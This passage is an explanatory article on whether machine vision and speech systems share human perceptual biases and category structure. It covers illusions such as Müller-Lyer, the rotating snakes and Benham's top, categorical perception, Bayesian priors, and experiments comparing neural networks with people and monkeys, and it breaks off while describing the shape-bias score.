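# Whether AI systems share human perceptual and categorisation biases

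## What perceptual biases and categories are, and what sharing them would mean

A perceptual bias is a systematic difference between what someone sees, hears or reports and what is physically there. The textbook example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889. It shows two lines of equal length, one with short fins that fold back over the line like arrowheads, and one with fins that spread outward from its ends. The line with outward fins looks longer, even after the viewer has measured both. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, recount how the philosopher Jerry Fodor used this in the 1980s to argue that beliefs have little access to the processes that produce visual appearances, since knowing that the lines are equal does not make them look equal.

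Hearing has a comparable effect, in which people hear a smooth change in a sound as a jump from one syllable to another. The English consonants b and p differ mainly in voice onset time, the interval between the lips opening and the vocal cords starting to vibrate. This interval is typically near 0 milliseconds for b and near 60 for p, with the boundary at about 20. Kutlu, Chiu and McMurray (2022), in *Moving away from deficiency models*, describe the classic result that listeners easily tell a sound at 10 milliseconds from one at 30 but do poorly with 40 against 60, although both pairs differ by 20 milliseconds. The boundary falls between 10 and 30, whereas 40 and 60 both count as p. Alvin Liberman and his collaborators found the effect in 1957 with a series of evenly spaced artificial syllables running from b through d to g. *Human Perception as a Phenomenon of Quantization* describes how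 the chance of hearing b dropped rapidly at one point in the series, and how d gave way to g just as rapidly further along.

Computer programs that label photographs or transcribe speech also have to divide a continuous signal into groups, and they learn to do it from examples. The question is which human biases appear in these programs, which do not, and which biases the programs have that people lack. One view is that machines whose architecture and training differ from those of humans will form categories that partly overlap with human ones. Testing this requires first defining the terms carefully, especially "shared".

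### Bias and category structure

Inductive bias, which differs from perceptual bias, is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. Suppose a learner has three data points, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and must predict the value at 4. The rule y = x fits all three. So does y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added product is zero at each known point. The straight line predicts 4 and the curve predicts 10. A learner that answers 4 has a preference for straight lines, or for short formulas, that it did not get from those three points. This preference is not a mistake, and it is usually why the learner predicts well. It can still produce a perceptual bias when the learner interprets an unusual figure in a way that works for most scenes.

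A category structure is the way a system divides things into groups: where the boundaries lie, which members are central, and which groups are near each other. Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, supplied much of the vocabulary for describing this in the 1970s. Her participants rated a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they confirmed that good examples belonged to a category faster than they did for poor ones. These results contradicted an older view that treated a category as a definition every member satisfies equally. This grading of members is called typicality, and a prototype is the best example, or a summary of the features that good examples tend to have. Rosch and her colleague Carolyn Mervis found that typical members share many attributes with the rest of their category and few with neighbouring categories.

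Categories also nest, so the same object can be a piece of furniture, a chair and a kitchen chair. Rosch and her colleagues called the middle level, "chair" in this example, the basic level. Chairs have many attributes and an overall shape in common. Pieces of furniture lack most of those shared attributes and have no common shape, while kitchen chairs have only a little more in common than chairs do. Adults usually name a picture at the basic level, and children learn those names early. Two systems could therefore agree that robins and penguins are birds but differ over which bird is typical, or over whether to sort a penguin as a "bird" or a "penguin".

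Categorical perception, the effect in the b and p example, occurs when an observer tells two items apart more easily if they lie on opposite sides of a category boundary than if they are equally far apart within one category. Goldstone and Hendrickson (2010), in *Categorical Perception*, describe it more broadly as the influence of an observer's categories on what they perceive. According to *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks*, experimenters observe it more reliably with consonants than with vowels.

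The early experiments also led to a stronger claim, that listeners discard everything about a speech sound except its category. McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, concludes that 50 years of work have ruled out the strongest forms of this claim and left little strong evidence for any form. He regards the effect as a product of the laboratory tasks. One experiment that Kutlu and colleagues review tracked the eyes of people who heard a word somewhere between "beach" and "peach" and clicked on the matching picture. Even on trials where they clicked on the beach, they looked more at the peach when the voice onset time was 10 milliseconds than when it was 0, so they had detected a difference well within the b category. An abrupt change in someone's answers therefore doesn't prove an abrupt change in what they hear, and the same caution applies to machines.

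### Why no learner is free of bias

In 1969 the theoretical physicist Satosi Watanabe published a proof that rules out a neutral observer, one that groups things by how similar they really are. A machine would therefore not be neutral even if its builders kept human habits out of it. Watanabe defined similarity as the number of properties two things share. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Andersen's story, because by that count a duckling is exactly as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

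A predicate is anything that is true or false of each object, and two predicates that are true of the same objects count as one. With three objects, swan A, swan B and a duckling, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible predicates, because each predicate is either true or false of each object.

| The predicate is true of | Swans A and B both have it | Swan A and the duckling both have it | Swan B and the duckling both have it |
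|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no | no |
| swan A only | no | no | no |
| swan B only | no | no | no |
| the duckling only | no | no | no |
| swans A and B | yes | no | no |
| swan A and the duckling | no | yes | no |
| swan B and the duckling | no | no | yes |
| all three | yes | yes | yes |

Every pair shares exactly 2 predicates. (If predicates false of both objects also count, every pair agrees on 4 of the 8.) Every pair also shares equally many predicates when there are more objects. With n objects there are 2ⁿ predicates, and any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because a predicate true of both can be either true or false of each of the other n − 2 objects. With ten objects, there are 1,024 predicates and every pair shares 256.

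An observer who ignores predicates like "true of swan B and the duckling only" and counts only natural properties, such as colour and neck length, is already weighting some predicates over others, and the choice changes the result. For example, if a swan is white and long-necked, a goose is white and short-necked, and a duckling is grey and short-necked, the duckling differs from the goose in one property and from the swan in two. The observer could instead replace neck length with a property called "matching", which an animal has if it is both white and long-necked or neither of these. This keeps the same information, because anyone who knows an animal's colour and whether it is matching can work out its neck length. But the swan and the duckling are matching and the goose is not, so the duckling now differs from the swan in one property and from the goose in two.

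"Matching" looks contrived. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to explain why some properties are fit for generalising and others are not without relying on existing habits of language. W. V. Quine answered in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that people are born with a sense of similarity, which natural selection has shaped to favour groupings that lead to successful predictions.

Learning from examples runs into the same difficulty. Cullen Schaffer proved in 1994 that, averaged over all possible rules for sorting cases into true and false, no learning algorithm does better than guessing on cases it has not met. An algorithm that does better than guessing on some rules must do worse than guessing on others. Real learners can do better because the rules they meet are far from a random sample of all possible rules. An animal that groups tigers with other dangerous things is more likely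 to survive than one that groups them with harmless striped things. Some weighting is unavoidable, but all weightings need not be equally good, and a common world might push quite different learners towards similar ones.

### Three senses of "shared"

A machine shares a human bias in the weakest sense if it gives the same answer as people do, for example by picking the line with tails as the longer one in the Müller-Lyer figure. Guppies share the bias in this sense too. Amir and Firestone describe an experiment by Santacà and Agrillo, who gave each fish food for swimming to the longer of two lines and then showed it the illusion, in which the lines are equal. The fish tended to approach the line with tails. Control conditions ruled out a liking for the fins at the ends of the lines and a preference for whichever figure took up more space. Parakeets, pigeons, horses and capuchin monkeys also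 make choices consistent with the illusion. These choices alone don't show that the same process produces the bias in guppies and people.

In a stricter sense, a system shares a human bias if it makes the same pattern of errors. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, people misjudge the lines more as the angle of the fins becomes more acute, so a system that shares the bias should do the same. *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion* reports such a match in a computer model of the brain's visual pathway. A system is less likely to match a pattern by luck than a single answer, because there are many more ways to get the pattern wrong.

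In the strictest sense, a machine shares a human bias only if the same internal cause produces the error in both. Kutlu and colleagues give an example of two listeners who answer alike for different reasons. Both repeatedly hear a syllable near the boundary between b and p, and each answers "b" on 60% of trials. One sorts every sound into either b or p, but her hearing is noisy, so the same syllable falls sometimes on one side of the boundary and sometimes on the other. The other hears the same thing each time, a sound somewhat more like b than p, and divides his answers roughly in proportion. Their response curves could coincide across the whole range of syllables from b to p, and an experimenter who allows only "b" or "p" as answers cannot tell the listeners apart.

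Steep curves are no easier to interpret. A listener with finely graded hearing who always presses the button for the likelier consonant will look perfectly categorical. Something like this may happen as children grow up. In another experiment that Kutlu and colleagues discuss, with participants aged 7 to 18, the older ones had somewhat steeper curves in their picture choices, traditionally interpreted as sharper categories and less attention to detail. But their eye movements showed more sensitivity to fine acoustic differences than the youngest children's did. Kutlu and colleagues recommend a task in which listeners mark a point on a line between the two sounds, where the noisy listener should mark near the ends and the graded listener near the middle.

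How much a machine needs to share with humans depends on the purpose. Agreement in answers may be enough to predict how it will handle another drawing much like the last one. If nobody has tried the figure before, it helps a great deal to know that the machine's answers have the same cause as human answers, because a different cause will at some point produce different answers.

### What the machines are, and what researchers can read inside them

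The causes are easier to study in machines than in people because a researcher can record every step of a machine's computation. Nearly all the systems in question are neural networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a simple fixed rule. Training adjusts the multipliers, called weights, until the output suits the task.

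A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter is a grid of weights a few pixels wide, and its output is high wherever the patch beneath it resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so values deep in the network depend on large areas of the image. Because the same filter is applied at every position, the network has a built-in inductive bias towards treating a pattern as the same wherever it appears.

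A transformer cuts its input into pieces, such as fragments of words or square patches of an image, and keeps a list of numbers for each piece. At every layer, it updates each list with information from the other pieces, using their content to compute how much each contributes. It has a much weaker built-in preference for neighbouring pieces than a convolutional network, so it must learn more of this preference from training.

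A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. In a common design, one network turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model, usually a transformer trained on huge amounts of text, processes them together with the question. A wrong answer about an image can therefore come from the visual network or from what the language model has learned from text.

A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the list of numbers that encodes the input there. Researchers can measure how similar two representations are by the distance between their lists. If the list for a robin is closer to the list for a sparrow than to the list for a penguin, the network represents the robin as more like the sparrow at that layer. Researchers can compare these distances with human judgements even when the network produces no answer.

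A linear probe tests whether a network's representations contain information about a property. The researcher collects representations of many inputs with and without the property, then fits a weighted sum of the numbers in each representation to predict whether the input has it. If the sum also works on inputs not used in the fitting, the information is present and easy to extract, though the network may not use it. A model can also represent a distinction that it cannot report. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found models whose representations of numbers show a gap between 9 and 10, although the models could not state which numbers have one digit and which have two.

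### Where a bias can come from

One possible source of perceptual biases is the statistics of the world. If lines with a certain surround usually belong to longer objects, a visual system that has absorbed this pattern will tend to judge such lines as long. People can absorb it by learning during their lives or by inheriting a visual system that evolution has already adjusted. The two are hard to separate in most people, but Amir and Firestone point to subjects who were blind from birth, gained their sight and still saw the Müller-Lyer illusion, which counts in favour of inheritance. A machine doesn't inherit its visual system through evolution. It gets its statistics from training data or from engineers who build them in.

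Perceptual biases also come from the body and its sensors. According to some theories, the Müller-Lyer illusion arises from eye movements that overshoot the ends of the line. According to others, it arises from the loss of fine detail early in visual processing. A network that receives a still image makes no eye movements, but it may well lose fine detail.

Architecture and training task are a third candidate. For people, this means how the brain is wired and what they use perception for, and for a network, its layers and what its designers trained it to do. A program whose only task is to name the main object in a photograph has no evident need to judge lengths accurately.

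Learners also pick up categories from the language of the people around them. According to *Categorical perception and language evolution*, infants appear able to tell apart the sounds of all languages, and as they hear more of their own, they begin to group sounds that it does not contrast. Adult speakers of Japanese have trouble telling apart English l and r, which both fall within a single Japanese category. Language overlaps with the statistics of the world, since speech is part of what an infant hears, but it is listed separately because its category boundaries were drawn by other people.

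Even in people, it has proved difficult to identify the source of a particular bias. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits tested the Müller-Lyer figure in more than a dozen societies and reported large differences, with a strong illusion among students in Illinois and almost none among San foragers in southern Africa. They attributed the differences to carpentry, arguing that people who grow up among walls and right angles learn to read the fins as the corners of rooms and buildings. Amir and Firestone argue that this is almost certainly false. In 1905 W. H. R. Rivers had found that two forest peoples of India, the Urális and the Sholagas, experienced the illusion more strongly than his English participants. The guppies that saw the illusion had grown up among gravel and plants, in a tank whose transparent walls could have shown them concave corners at most,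 never convex ones. Amir and Firestone's case against carpentry as the origin of this illusion is strong, but the role of culture in other illusions remains in dispute.

With the sources laid out, the argument for partial overlap runs as follows.

1. Every perceptual bias and every category boundary has some source, or several.
2. Where the source of a bias recurs in another system, the bias will recur there.
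3. Machines have some of the human sources. Photographs carry the statistics of the visible world, and text carries the distinctions that people draw in language.
4. Machines lack other human sources, among them a living body and an evolutionary history, and they have some that people lack, such as a fixed grid of pixels.
5. So the biases and categories of machines will overlap with human ones in part.

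The second premise is the weakest. The source of a bias may be present without producing the bias. Pet dogs in Britain live among as many right angles as their owners do, but the one study of them that Amir and Firestone cite found no Müller-Lyer illusion. A bias can also occur without its human source. Several theories of the Müller-Lyer illusion have had some experimental success, and Amir and Firestone report a growing suspicion that more than one mechanism produces it. If a person has two mechanisms that produce the same error, a machine might have only one of them, or a third that no person has.

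The conclusion that human and machine biases partially overlap is also so modest that almost any result would fit it. Only perfect agreement or a complete lack of agreement would count against it, and few people expect either. The claim becomes testable when its proponents specify which biases should recur in machines, which should not, and what source explains each case. An experimenter can then change one source and hold the others fixed, for example by training the same network on different images, or different networks on the same images. If a bias persists after its supposed source is removed, the explanation of that bias is wrong, or at best incomplete, even if the machine's categories resemble human ones overall.

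## Biases that come from learning natural scenes

A camera records much the same scenes as an eye, so the statistics of the world are the source of human bias that a machine can most easily share. The light that reaches an eye or a lens is rarely enough to determine what is there. A patch of grey could come from white paper in shadow or dark paper in sunlight. A visual system therefore has to combine what it measures with what it has learned about which scenes are common. Inference that works well for most scenes will go wrong on unusual ones, and on this account many illusions are errors of this kind.

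### Why a good estimator is biased

Researchers usually put the account in Bayesian terms, after the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The prior is what the observer expects before measuring anything. It has a mean and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The measurement is the true value plus random noise from the sensors. If the prior and the noise are both Gaussian (bell-shaped), the best estimate is a weighted average:

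estimate = w × measurement + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

An imaginary observer judges how fast things move to the right, counting leftward motion as negative. Most things in its world are still or slow, so its prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 (a variance of 16). Its sensors measure a speed of 10. If the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 3 (a variance of 9), the weight on the measurement, w, is 16 / (16 + 9) = 0.64 and the estimate is 6.4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, w is 16 / 17, or about 0.94, and the estimate is about 9.4.

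Both estimates are lower than the measurement, but they are good inferences because weighting reduces the average error. With the noisier sensors, an observer who took each measurement at face value would have an average squared error of 9, while the weighted estimate reduces this to 5.76. The average improves because estimates are more accurate for slow objects, which are common. Estimates are less accurate for fast objects. For an object that really moves at 10, the average squared error rises from 9 to about 16.6.

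According to the formula, a machine with sharper sensors than ours, in the same world, should also judge fast things to be slower than they are, but by less. A machine that learned from a different world could overestimate speed instead. If everything in its training videos moved at around 20, with the same spread of 4, the noisier sensors would turn a measured speed of 10 into an estimate of 0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 20 = 13.6.

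Vision scientists use the same arithmetic to explain real perceptual effects. *Hemifield-Specific Motion Extrapolation Reveals Limits of Interhemispheric Integration* favours the Kalman filter, a version that updates over time, as an explanation of the mistakes people make about where a moving object was when it flashed. The object's earlier movement supplies the prior. The longer the object has been moving, the less noisy the prior is and the more accurately people locate the flash.

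A neural network can learn a prior from its training data without anyone writing one in. If a network is successfully trained to minimise its average squared error, its output for a given input is the average of all the true values that go with that input. In the Gaussian case, that average is the weighted estimate above. Training a network to restore damaged pictures, or to predict the next frame of a video, can therefore lead it to develop biases without any human description of what the pictures contain.

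Guessing the missing parts of a natural scene works only if such scenes are regular enough to predict. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, a review of how people see colour away from the centre of gaze, offers evidence that they are. It describes a network that learned to restore colour to the outer regions of a photograph, given those regions in grey and the centre in colour. The restored colours were plausible and blended smoothly with the centre.

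### Brightness and colour

Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) ran one of the early tests on networks trained without descriptions. *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions* studied convolutional networks trained for three image-repair tasks: removing noise from photographs, removing blur, and correcting for the colour of the light that fell on a scene (computational colour constancy). The networks' outputs for brightness and colour illusions departed from the physical values in the way human judgements do. How closely they matched varied with the architecture and the size of the pattern. Gomez-Villa and colleagues believe the illusions are a by-product of learning the repair tasks.

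The simple formula doesn't fully explain brightness illusions. In the standard example, a grey patch on a black background looks lighter than the same grey on white. If the observer averaged the patch with its surroundings, the patch on black would look darker. The inference account therefore has to include lighting. A dark background suggests dim light, and a surface that reflects this much light in dim conditions must be pale. A network trained for colour constancy has to learn something like this, but it is less clear why a network that only removes noise would.

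In a follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa and Martin (2019) confirmed the effect in more complex scenes, then tested the networks the way psychologists test people. They concluded, more cautiously, that the networks' illusions might differ significantly in nature from human ones. The networks agree with people only in the weakest sense, because their answers shift in the same direction but the pattern of errors may not match.

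### PredNet and the rotating snakes

The best-known case is a motion illusion, the Rotating Snakes, by the psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka. It is a still picture of rings made of repeating blue, black, yellow and white segments, but most people see the rings turn. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) tested the picture on PredNet, a network that other engineers had designed to predict video.

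PredNet is based on a theory of the brain called predictive coding. Each layer predicts its next input, and the network passes only the difference between the prediction and the actual input up to the next layer. Higher layers also send information down to lower ones, which helps form the next prediction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one.

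Watanabe and colleagues trained the network on about five hours of unlabelled, uncaptioned video from a day at Disney World in Florida, recorded by participants with cameras on their caps. The network had not been shown the illusion. They first tested it on film of a real propeller turning at 15 revolutions a minute. They gave the network 20 frames, had it predict the 21st, then fed this prediction back in and had it predict the 22nd. They used a standard program to measure the motion between the two predicted frames. After training on 40,000 images or more, the network predicted rotation in the right direction.

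For the illusion, the 20 frames were identical copies of one still picture. Even so, after about 400,000 training images, PredNet's predicted frames showed the rings slightly turned in the direction people report. In a version with four rings, it predicted clockwise and counter-clockwise rotation where people see each. The motion was small, averaging 0.081 pixels between predicted frames in a picture 160 pixels wide. In a control image with the same shapes and colour sequence, which people see as still, the motion averaged 0.013 pixels and was not a rotation.

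People can make one ring appear to stop by looking directly at it, while the others go on turning at the edge of vision. In PredNet, however, all four rings turned at once. The network has no centre of gaze and processes the whole frame at the same resolution, so it has no equivalent of fixating on a ring. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge this difference and add that, for people, the speed of each ring varies from moment to moment. They suggest treating PredNet as an abstract reproduction of a small part of visual processing.

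Eye movements may matter more than that suggests. In Discover's *Optical Illusions Can Trick Artificial Intelligence, Just Like They Fool Us*, the neuroscientist Susana Martínez-Conde says the illusion works only if the eyes move, even if just by the tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades. The article also cites a 2026 experiment in which everyone in a group with an average age of about 23 saw the motion, compared with 16% of a group averaging 74. If experience of natural scenes were the whole cause, the older group should have seen it at least as well. The relevant learning may finish early in life, but some change in ageing eyes or brains would still have to explain why fewer older people saw the motion.

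Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rotating Snakes Illusion Reveals Limitations of Visual-Motion Models in Explaining Human Vision*, note that later work did not find the effect robustly across different copies of PredNet. Every network starts training from random weights, so two copies with the same design and the same training videos can end up different. Watanabe and colleagues averaged their measurements over seven amounts of training, which shows that the effect persisted as training went on but not that it would appear with different starting weights.

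Rosario and colleagues then tested seven models that estimate motion between frames. They showed each model the still picture, its sudden appearance on a blank screen, and a small shift that imitated a microsaccade. Nearly all of the models measured real rotation correctly, but none produced the continuous rotation that people see in the illusion. A network called Dual, whose design imitates two motion-processing areas of the brain, came closest. It produced patches of counter-clockwise motion for a grey version of the figure but clockwise motion for a blue and yellow version, while people see both turning counter-clockwise. These models learned to measure motion rather than to predict frames, so their failure doesn't refute the predictive account. It does show that a system can be good at detecting real motion without reproducing the illusion.

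### Matching output without a matching cause

Even if PredNet reproduced the illusion every time, the cause could still differ from the human one. *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) gives a serious alternative explanation, based on a model made of simple motion detectors whose outputs level off at high values before the model adds them up. The model learns nothing, has no settings to adjust and makes no predictions, yet it produces the illusion both when the pattern appears in front of a steady eye and when the eye jumps across it. Other proposed causes include a difference in how fast brain cells respond to high and low contrast, and a reflex widening of the pupil.

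Control images answer part of this objection. A network might predict motion in any ring of bright segments, or its predictions might drift the same way whatever the picture. After 100,000 to 300,000 training images, wide areas of PredNet's predicted frames did drift in one direction, for reasons that Watanabe and colleagues could not identify. A network with either fault would also have predicted motion in the control image, which looks still to people. With more training, PredNet predicted almost none there, so the motion it predicted in the illusion must have depended on something about the arrangement that makes people see motion.

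But a control image rules out only the causes that would have the same effect in both pictures. To separate the rest, an experimenter needs figures for which the candidate causes would produce different results. With certain shades of grey, people see a weak motion in the opposite direction, a reversal that Bach and Atala-Gérard's detector model predicts. Testing a predictive network on those greys would reveal more about the cause of the illusion than testing it on more pictures in which the snakes turn the usual way.

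Cheng, Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, removed components of Dual, which had again come closest to people in a comparison of ten models. Detectors for simple moving brightness could not reproduce the snakes illusion by themselves. The model also needed more complex motion features, and feedback loops to join local signals into one rotation. It responded most strongly to the imitation microsaccades, which agrees with Martínez-Conde's point about eye movements. The simple detectors were enough to reproduce the Ouchi illusion, so motion illusions need not all share one cause.

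In *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images using predictive deep neural networks*, Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) ran 1,500 images through predictive networks, which clearly separated motion illusions from ordinary photographs and paintings. In *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021) used such networks to create new figures, which people then saw as moving. This is a harder test than reproducing a famous illusion, because nobody could have chosen the network for its success on figures that did not yet exist.

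### Changing what the network has watched

The most direct way to test whether a bias comes from the statistics of the world is to change those statistics. Ueda, Sinapayen and Watanabe (2026) did this in *Predictive Networks Generate Motion-Induced Color Illusions*, using Benham's top, a disc with black arcs on a white ground. People see faint colours on the disc when it spins, an effect that has puzzled scientists for about 200 years. The researchers trained networks to predict the next frame of natural videos. When they then showed the networks the spinning disc, faint colours appeared in the predicted frames.

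According to Nautilus' *AI Can See Optical Illusions* (2026), these colours changed as the ones humans see do when the researchers moved the arcs or reversed the spin. The colours also depended on the training videos. The researchers used natural scenes, then computer-generated ones, and finally plain moving squares in red, green and blue. The illusory colours followed the colours of the moving objects, according to the National Institute for Basic Biology's *Why Do We See Colors in a Black-and-White Top?* (2026). Ueda and colleagues propose that the networks learned to associate patterns of motion with colours, and so treated the arcs as moving objects of the matching colour.

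This is stronger evidence about cause than the snakes provided, because changing the training videos changed the bias. But the evidence is about networks rather than people. The older explanation of Benham's top is that the effect arises in the retina, and Ueda and colleagues say only that prediction in the brain may complement what the retina does. If learning produces the effect in people too, those who grow up among moving things of different colours should see somewhat different colours on the disc. The experiment also shows how easily the overlap between human and network biases could be lost, since the same network trained on different videos produced the same kind of illusion in different colours.

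### Which effects need training at all

*Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations between brains and deep networks* (Jacob, Pramod and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt at a survey wider than tests of single illusions. It tested networks trained to recognise objects for a long list of effects known from human perception and brain recordings, restating every effect as a comparison of distances between representations.

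The Thatcher effect is an example. Turning the eyes and mouth upside down in a photograph of a face makes it look grotesque, but the change is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. If a model shows the same effect, the distance between its representations of the normal and altered faces should be larger when the faces are upright than when they are inverted. The table gives some of the results.

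| Effect | What it is in people | Where Jacob and colleagues found it |
|---|---|---|
| Global advantage | the overall shape of a figure registers before its details | in networks with random weights |
| Thatcher effect | flipped features stand out only in an upright face | in trained networks |
| Mirror confusion | left-right mirror images look more alike than top-bottom ones | in trained networks |
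| Weber's law | a change has to be larger to be noticeable on a larger object | in trained networks |
| Occlusion | a partly covered shape looks whole | absent after training |
| Natural parts | objects seem to divide at their joints | absent after training |
| 3D shape | line drawings look like solid objects | absent after training |

An effect that appears with random weights cannot come from natural scenes, because the network has not seen any. It must come from the architecture or from properties of the test images themselves. The Thatcher effect needs training, and photographs offer an obvious reason: most of the faces in them are upright, so a network gets little practice with inverted ones. The missing effects mostly concern solid objects and what lies behind other things, which a network can perhaps ignore if its only task is to name what is in a still photograph. Unlike PredNet,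 these networks did learn from human labels, so the survey can't separate the influence of scenes from that of the categories people chose. (Whether such networks go by shape or by texture is a separate question.)

The Thatcher effect has since also appeared in generative models. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested 25 open models that generate images or video. Such models typically learn by predicting what would restore a picture after random noise has been added to it. Fukiage used the average size of the prediction error as a measure of how improbable a picture is for the model.

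The raw error is a poor guide to how natural a picture looks. Deleting a cast shadow makes a scene physically wrong but can lower the error, because a simpler picture is easier to predict. Fukiage therefore compared pairs of pictures with almost the same content. One set had 140 faces, upright and inverted, with and without flipped eyes and mouths. Another had 288 pairs of computer-rendered scenes in which a mirror reversal had made the shadows, the reflections or the direction of the light inconsistent with the rest of the scene. About 250 people rated how natural the pictures looked.

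Flipped features raised the models' error far more in upright faces than in inverted ones, just as they bothered people far more. Across individual pictures, the best models' rise in error correlated with the drop in human ratings at 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes, so the models' errors accounted for about 70% of the variation in human ratings for faces and about 40% for scenes. People overlook many lighting errors that a strict physics simulator would detect, and the models shared some of this tolerance. But when the hue of a reflection was slightly wrong, people remained sensitive to the mismatch while the models' response fell.

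The best models also tracked human ratings more closely than 12 networks that encode images rather than generate them, even though Fukiage picked the most favourable layer of each encoder. Fukiage notes that the comparison is uneven, because the distance between two representations measures how much a picture has changed, not whether it has changed for the worse. Many of the generators had also trained on captioned pictures, so human descriptions had helped to shape them even though the test used an empty or neutral prompt. This problem is worse in vision-language models that answer questions about illusions, since the answers may have been in their training data.

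### Biases from the last few seconds

All of these biases come from regularities that hold over many hours of video or millions of photographs. Human perception also changes with what a person saw a moment ago. After watching something drift to the right for a while, people see a stationary object as displaced slightly to the left. This is one form of the motion aftereffect. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) used it to compare people, monkeys and networks in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position* (*Current Biology*).

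Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes for 30 seconds, then for another 3 seconds between trials. In each trial, they saw a picture of an object for a tenth of a second and clicked where its centre had been. Their clicks shifted left by an average of 0.20 degrees of visual angle after rightward motion and right by 0.13 degrees after leftward motion, with no vertical shift.

In macaque monkeys, the researchers recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's visual pathway best known for recognising objects. Before the monkeys were exposed to motion, the researchers fitted a linear probe to read an object's position from the activity of the recorded cells. They applied the probe again, without refitting it, after the monkeys had watched the stripes. The positions it gave shifted left by 0.71 degrees after rightward motion. After leftward motion they shifted right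 by 0.14 degrees, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The monkey results therefore support an effect for only one direction of motion, and they concern only what an experimenter can read from the cells, since the monkeys did not report what they saw.

The researchers tested the networks with the same procedure. For each system, the table gives the average difference between the positions after leftward and rightward motion. A positive number means a shift in the same direction as in humans.

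| System | Difference in position (degrees) |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33 |
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex | 0.84 |
| Five image-recognition networks with simulated fatigue | −0.0002 to 0.002 |
| SlowFast, a network trained on video | 0.019 |
| ConvRNN, a network with feedback loops | −0.002 |

An ordinary image-recognition network could not have passed this test, because it processes each picture independently and so always gives the same position for the same picture. The researchers therefore added simulated fatigue, making each unit's activity decay at rates they had measured in the monkeys' cells. This made the positions noisier but did not shift them to one side. SlowFast and ConvRNN carry information from earlier frames into later ones, so their failure is more informative. All the networks' representations contained information about position, and in some it was easier to read out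 than in the monkeys' cells.

The researchers produced the shift in a network by working out how exposure to motion had changed the monkeys' responses and imposing the same change on the network's representations. This shows that a network's representations can hold such a bias, but it doesn't explain how the bias arises, because the researchers took the change from animals that already had it.

The simple Bayesian formula doesn't explain the motion aftereffect either. If several seconds of rightward motion taught an observer to expect more of it, the prior mean would move to the right and a still object should seem to drift right. People instead see it drift left, so the aftereffect can't come just from expecting what was common in the recent past.

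Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) presents the result as a general limit of current AI vision, but the experiments cover only seven networks, and several are old, including AlexNet from 2012 and SlowFast from 2019. The finding also may not extend to every effect of recent history. *IT Duration Coding Reflects Stimulus History, and Video ANNs Qualitatively Approximate This Computation* (Chuaqui, Dunnhofer and Kar, 2026) reports that video networks roughly reproduce the effect of recent history on how the same brain area encodes duration. The aftereffect result has also changed since a 2024 conference abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models*, in which Yakubovskaya and colleagues reported that SlowFast showed a bias similar to the monkeys'. The 2026 study puts SlowFast's bias at about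 a seventeenth of the human shift. The evidence that video networks largely fail to reproduce the aftereffect would be stronger if another laboratory repeated the test on newer ones.

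## Which image features networks use and which they ignore

A network and a person can give a photograph the same label for different reasons. An ordinary picture of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so researchers can't tell from the answer "cat" which of them mattered. To find out, they have to separate features that normally occur together. They have made pictures in which the features conflict, pictures with one feature weakened or removed, and pictures with changes that affect a network but hardly affect a person.

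### The cue-conflict experiment

Until the late 2010s, the usual account was that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) combine edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by showing people and four networks hybrid pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

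Geirhos and colleagues made the hybrids by style transfer, in which a program adjusts the pixels of a picture until a trained network's representations of it meet two targets. For the cat with elephant skin, the first target is the network's representation of the cat photograph at each position, which preserves the layout. The second is how strongly different filters respond together to the elephant skin, averaged over the whole picture. Averaging discards position, so this target transfers the surface pattern without the elephant's outline. They made 1,280 hybrids covering 16 categories from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, using only pictures that all four networks had classified correctly.

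Each person saw a hybrid for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that no answer was right or wrong. The score for people and networks alike was

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape is the number of hybrids that a system puts in the category of the shape, and n_texture is the number it puts in the category of the texture. The score leaves out answers that match neither.

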